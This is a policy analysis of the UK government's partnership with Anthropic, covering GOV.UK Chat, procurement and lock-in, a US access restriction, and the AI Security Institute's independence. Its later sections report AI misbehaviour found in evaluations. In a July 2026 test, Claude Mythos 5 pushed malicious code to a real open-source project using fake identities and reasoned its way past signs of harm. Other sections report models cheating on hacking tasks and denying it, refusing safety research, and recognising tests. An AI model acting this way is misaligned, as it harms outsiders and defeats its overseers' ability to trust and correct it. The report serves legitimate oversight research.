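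DSIT hoped Chat would reduce pressure on government call centres, some of which receive around 100,000 calls a day. It estimated that the tool could handle up to half of those calls. In its first seven weeks, Chat answered about a sixth as many questions as one such centre gets in a day, so it was too early to look for an effect on calls. GDS planned to begin testing a version for the website later in 2026. In September, its guide still described Chat as "a new experimental AI tool".

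GOV.UK Chat does not owe its existence to the memorandum, and there is little evidence that the memorandum led to its move to Claude. Sam Dub, who leads the product, said GDS had tested several models, including open-source ones, and had chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable wait. GDS could have chosen Claude for that reason without a memorandum. However, the version of Claude in the app pilot dates from May 2025, three months after the signing, and Anthropic supplied advice and engineering support. The official record, which gives no price, lists the procurement route as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" without explaining what that is. It may have grown out of the memorandum, but the record doesn't mention the memorandum.

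### Deliverables

In March 2026 an MP asked DSIT whether it had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. Narayan answered on 18 March without saying yes or no. He referred the MP to the published texts and gave examples of work under way: Anthropic's assistant, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Ministry of Justice, and AISI's research with the companies. He named no target or deadline. Anthropic's memorandum contains none either, so the two sides had probably not agreed any. He also left out GOV.UK Chat, which GDS released eight days later, so the ministry may not have considered it a product of the memorandum.

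OpenAI's memorandum had produced less. The government said in reply to a freedom of information request that no trials had taken place under it. Anthropic's memorandum led to a competition and a named project, although there is no public record of the trial itself.

### Procurement and lock-in

The first objection to how DSIT bought the assistant is that the pilot was unpaid. Few companies can afford to give away a year of engineering, and techUK noted that the unpaid terms limited who could take part. DSIT had narrowed the field further in March 2025, when it asked for companies with their own language models and told consultancies and integrators that the first tenders would not be relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. That left large AI developers to compete, and any of them would presumably want something in return for the free work.

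Anthropic's most valuable return would be lock-in, meaning that the government would depend on it and find it costly to switch suppliers. By the time the government held a paid competition for a national service, Anthropic would have worked inside GOV.UK's systems for a year. The assistant might also hold a record of each user's earlier conversations, which a rival would have to transfer or do without.

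DSIT ran the pilot as an open competition, could stop the project at several points, and intended the Scale stage to lead to new procurements. Anthropic promised to pass on its knowledge to civil servants, and the memorandum left future purchases open. These protections against lock-in are reasonable, but they will be tested only when the government has to choose between keeping a working assistant and paying to replace it.

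GOV.UK Chat is better evidence that switching is possible, because GDS has apparently already moved it from one AI company to another. GDS also built the system to accept new models. When a reader asked why GDS had not hosted an open model itself, Dub replied that GDS kept the choice "under regular review". Leaving Amazon might be harder than leaving Anthropic, because Amazon also hosts the software, the database and the search index, and supplies the model that matches questions to passages.

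DSIT disclosed the exact version of Claude used in the app pilot and explained how the system handled personal data. It was much less open about how Anthropic came to supply either product.

### The June 2026 restriction

This dependence became a practical concern on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own overseas employees, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Alencar (2026) reported in *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* that officials cited national security and a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it, withdrawing both models from everyone because it had no quick way to sort users by nationality.

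Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption. *UK Seeks Exemption from US Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the request had made little progress three days after the announcement, because officials in Washington worried about the security risks of letting the technology leave the country. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was due to see Trump at the G7 summit that week. Both reports date from the first few days and don't establish how and when the order ended or whether Britain got its exemption.

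Neither Ingham nor Alencar reported any disruption to a British public service, and GOV.UK Chat was very probably unaffected. The order covered two models. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release only on 9 June, and Chat was already running on earlier versions of Claude. If Chat had gone down, people could still have searched GOV.UK. An assistant that remembered its users and guided them through applications would be harder to do without.

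Narayan said the most advanced AI in the world had been cut off for everyone in Britain "by a decision taken in another country", and that the answer was to build more capability at home. The government had already set up a £500 million fund for British developers. Saran (2026) likewise concluded in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies.

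The episode weakens Lord Vallance's argument that the memoranda would secure "resilient access" to the leading models. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying its foreign customers but could not. A binding contract would not have helped, because the decision belonged to the US government. For a tool like Chat, keeping an open model ready on the government's own servers would be a cheaper precaution than building a British rival to Claude. GDS has tested such models, so it should know roughly how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

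### Who is responsible now

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which was issuing press releases by December 2026, is only partly DSIT's successor. It is the former Department for Business and Trade, renamed and given a wider role in science and innovation. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed it as one of three departments that would share DSIT's work.

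Neither GOV.UK product clearly belongs to the partnership. The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK Chat and was to build the assistant with Anthropic, is now part of the culture department. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government leads overall AI strategy. The UK government's published summary of the changes does not specify who took over the Anthropic contract.

The Cabinet Office has since announced a similar project in *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (20 November 2026). Starting in January 2027, the government's own AI engineers are due to spend a year in the Liverpool City Region building publicly owned tools for jobseekers aged 16 to 24 and their advisers. DSIT had planned its pilot for an overlapping age group, but neither Narayan nor the employment minister mentioned the Anthropic assistant in their statements about the new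 project.

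## Can the AI Security Institute test a company the government has partnered with?

The British government uses Anthropic's models in public services and also tests them for danger. Anthropic presented these roles as complementary when it announced the GOV.UK assistant for jobseekers in January 2026. It said that it was still working closely with AISI on testing, and that the safeguards and evaluation methods they developed together would inform how public bodies used Claude. A sceptic could see a conflict of interest, since ministers who have put Claude on GOV.UK have a reason to hope that AISI finds nothing alarming in it.

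The officials who promote AI have always worked close to those who test it. DSIT housed both groups until July 2026, and AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, alongside the officials responsible for getting the public sector to adopt AI.

### The case for separation

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, raised the objection in response to the renaming of AISI. She saw the institute's new work with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She argued that such systems were themselves a security risk, because hackers could exploit their weaknesses and adversaries could extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in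 the name of security and pass systems before they were ready. She argued that the flaws were not easy to patch and called for independent evaluation that "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

Khlaaf was talking about military and intelligence uses, and her statement doesn't mention the Anthropic memorandum, but her reasoning still applies to it. An evaluator may test less rigorously, or publish less, if its employer wants the product to succeed. That is as true of a website for jobseekers as of a defence system, though the stakes are lower.

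The worry is more serious because AISI has no basis in statute, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model, require changes to one or block a release. Ministers had still not given it the statutory basis they proposed in January 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability from political theory, which requires that someone can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that the same body can impose consequences. AISI can observe when a company lets it, but its only way to impose consequences is to publish what it finds.

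Concerns about AISI's powers and impartiality predate the memorandum. In October 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest) noted that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. It also reported the criticism that closeness to industry, while productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. AISI was by then already testing Claude models before their release. The memorandum didn't change AISI's powers or access, but it gave the rest of the government more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

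Khlaaf's remedy also has a drawback that she did not discuss. An institute without legal powers sees only what companies choose to show it, and they show more to people they trust. AISI can test models with the developers' filters against hacking switched off because it is "a trusted testing partner", in the words of UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026. If AISI gave up those relationships without gaining a legal right of access, it would probably become more independent but less well informed. The AI bill was the obvious way to make it both independent and well informed.

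### What AISI has tested since February 2025

Some of AISI's published tests of Claude are about alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. Three were Anthropic's: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. AISI described this work as part of its "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic".

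The researchers confirmed no case of sabotage, but they found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, an awkward result for a company that presents safety as its purpose. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not that of the fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5. By October 2026 it could read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models too, so Anthropic was no longer unusually open in this respect.

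AISI later repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. It reported that neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and that both refused to help with that research much less often than earlier models had. But every model it tested could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, so good behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

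Other tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, "a step up over previous frontier models". According to gentic.news's summary of later results, one exercise simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network that takes human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier version. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Such results are only partly unfavourable to Anthropic, because evidence that its model is dangerous is also evidence that it is very capable.

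The strongest claim that AISI's work changes anything came in March 2026, when Narayan answered a parliamentary question about what the partnerships had delivered. He said that the institute helped to find vulnerabilities in developers' models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic "have addressed dozens of such issues" before release. If so, AISI influences releases without having any power over them. But Narayan did not say how serious the problems were or how many the companies had left unfixed, and "dozens" could mean dozens each or dozens between them. He also had every reason to describe the partnerships' results favourably.

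AISI's staff study Anthropic and also do research with it. Robert Kirk, an AISI researcher, worked with Anthropic staff on a study of how models misbehave when they act with little supervision, which Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog in summer 2026. They tested models from six companies, including Anthropic. Kirk was also an author of the October 2026 investigation described below. This overlap makes it hard to call the institute insulated from Anthropic, though some overlap is probably unavoidable because few people have the skills for this work.

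AISI has continued to study loss of control, which some doubted it would do after it was renamed. Besides running the sabotage tests, it published *Loss of oversight* in May 2026, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI had caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

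It is less clear whether AISI still examines societal effects, such as the effects of AI on public opinion. The Google DeepMind memorandum mentions "societal resilience", so the subject had not disappeared from the government's plans. The tests of Claude described here are about hacking and sabotage, so they are not evidence either way.

### The July 2026 test

The best available test of AISI's independence began with an accident. In late July 2026, the institute was comparing two simulated networks that it used to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models through them, 122 times in all, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters off. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 failed to complete its task by the permitted route, then submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source software project. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code,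 but the maintainer refused.

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI published its first account within about a week and was frank about its own mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had set up some of the tasks wrongly, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on the 28th. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's first response, that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable AI agents safely. That was fair, given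 AISI's errors, but it drew attention away from the model and towards the test.

The second account, on 23 October, was more critical of the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

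They concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often decided that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons that did not support this, such as a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. The bad reasons they identified all favoured the conclusion that allowed the model to continue.

To check whether this result was a one-off, the same team ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were at or close to zero.

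Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, and the two organisations agreed on the basic facts. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the behaviour as severe.

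Anthropic and the AISI team disagreed about why the newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested improved training might have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. Mythos 5 had considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. The AISI team therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at noticing tests.

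That refusal is probably the strongest sign of independence in the record. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the more favourable explanation, and AISI had been sharing and discussing findings with the company's researchers throughout. Legal powers would not have settled the question either. Rost points out that models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's inner workings and training records does not solve this.

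AISI depended on Anthropic for more than goodwill, however. It ran the simulations on its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic staff helped to develop, and used Claude Opus 5 to conduct the tests and classify the results. Opus 5 was also one of the eight models under test. AISI still found problems with Mythos 5, but a Claude model is poorly placed to find any blind spot that Anthropic's models share. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning, but they could not establish this because they lacked the necessary information about how Anthropic had trained it.

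AISI had a second conflict of interest, unrelated to the partnership, because it was investigating an accident it had helped to cause. A long report on the model's failings could have distracted readers from the test's design. AISI reduced that risk by admitting its errors first and sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

AISI named a government partner's model as the worst of eight while GOV.UK was using that partner's technology. This counts against the fear that it would go easy on Anthropic. But the July incident was unusually hard to keep quiet, because Mythos 5 had approached strangers on a public website, and AISI had to contact the people affected and work with GitHub, which hosts the project, to clean up. Anthropic had also already deployed Mythos 5 in June, so no release depended on the findings.

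A harder test would be a bad result from a private evaluation before release, when publishing it could delay a product. Outsiders don't know how many such results there have been or what happened to them. Narayan's "dozens" of fixed problems suggest that AISI finds many it doesn't describe publicly. There may be good reasons for that, since a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers, but it means outsiders have to rely on the word of AISI and the company, whose closeness is in question.

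Anthropic never withdrew its cooperation, so the case doesn't show how AISI would cope if a company did. AISI could still test whatever the company sold to the public, though presumably with the filters on and without the full record of the model's reasoning that made the October investigation possible. It would also hear less about incidents elsewhere. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four other incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests built by an outside firm. No British law required the company to report them to AISI.
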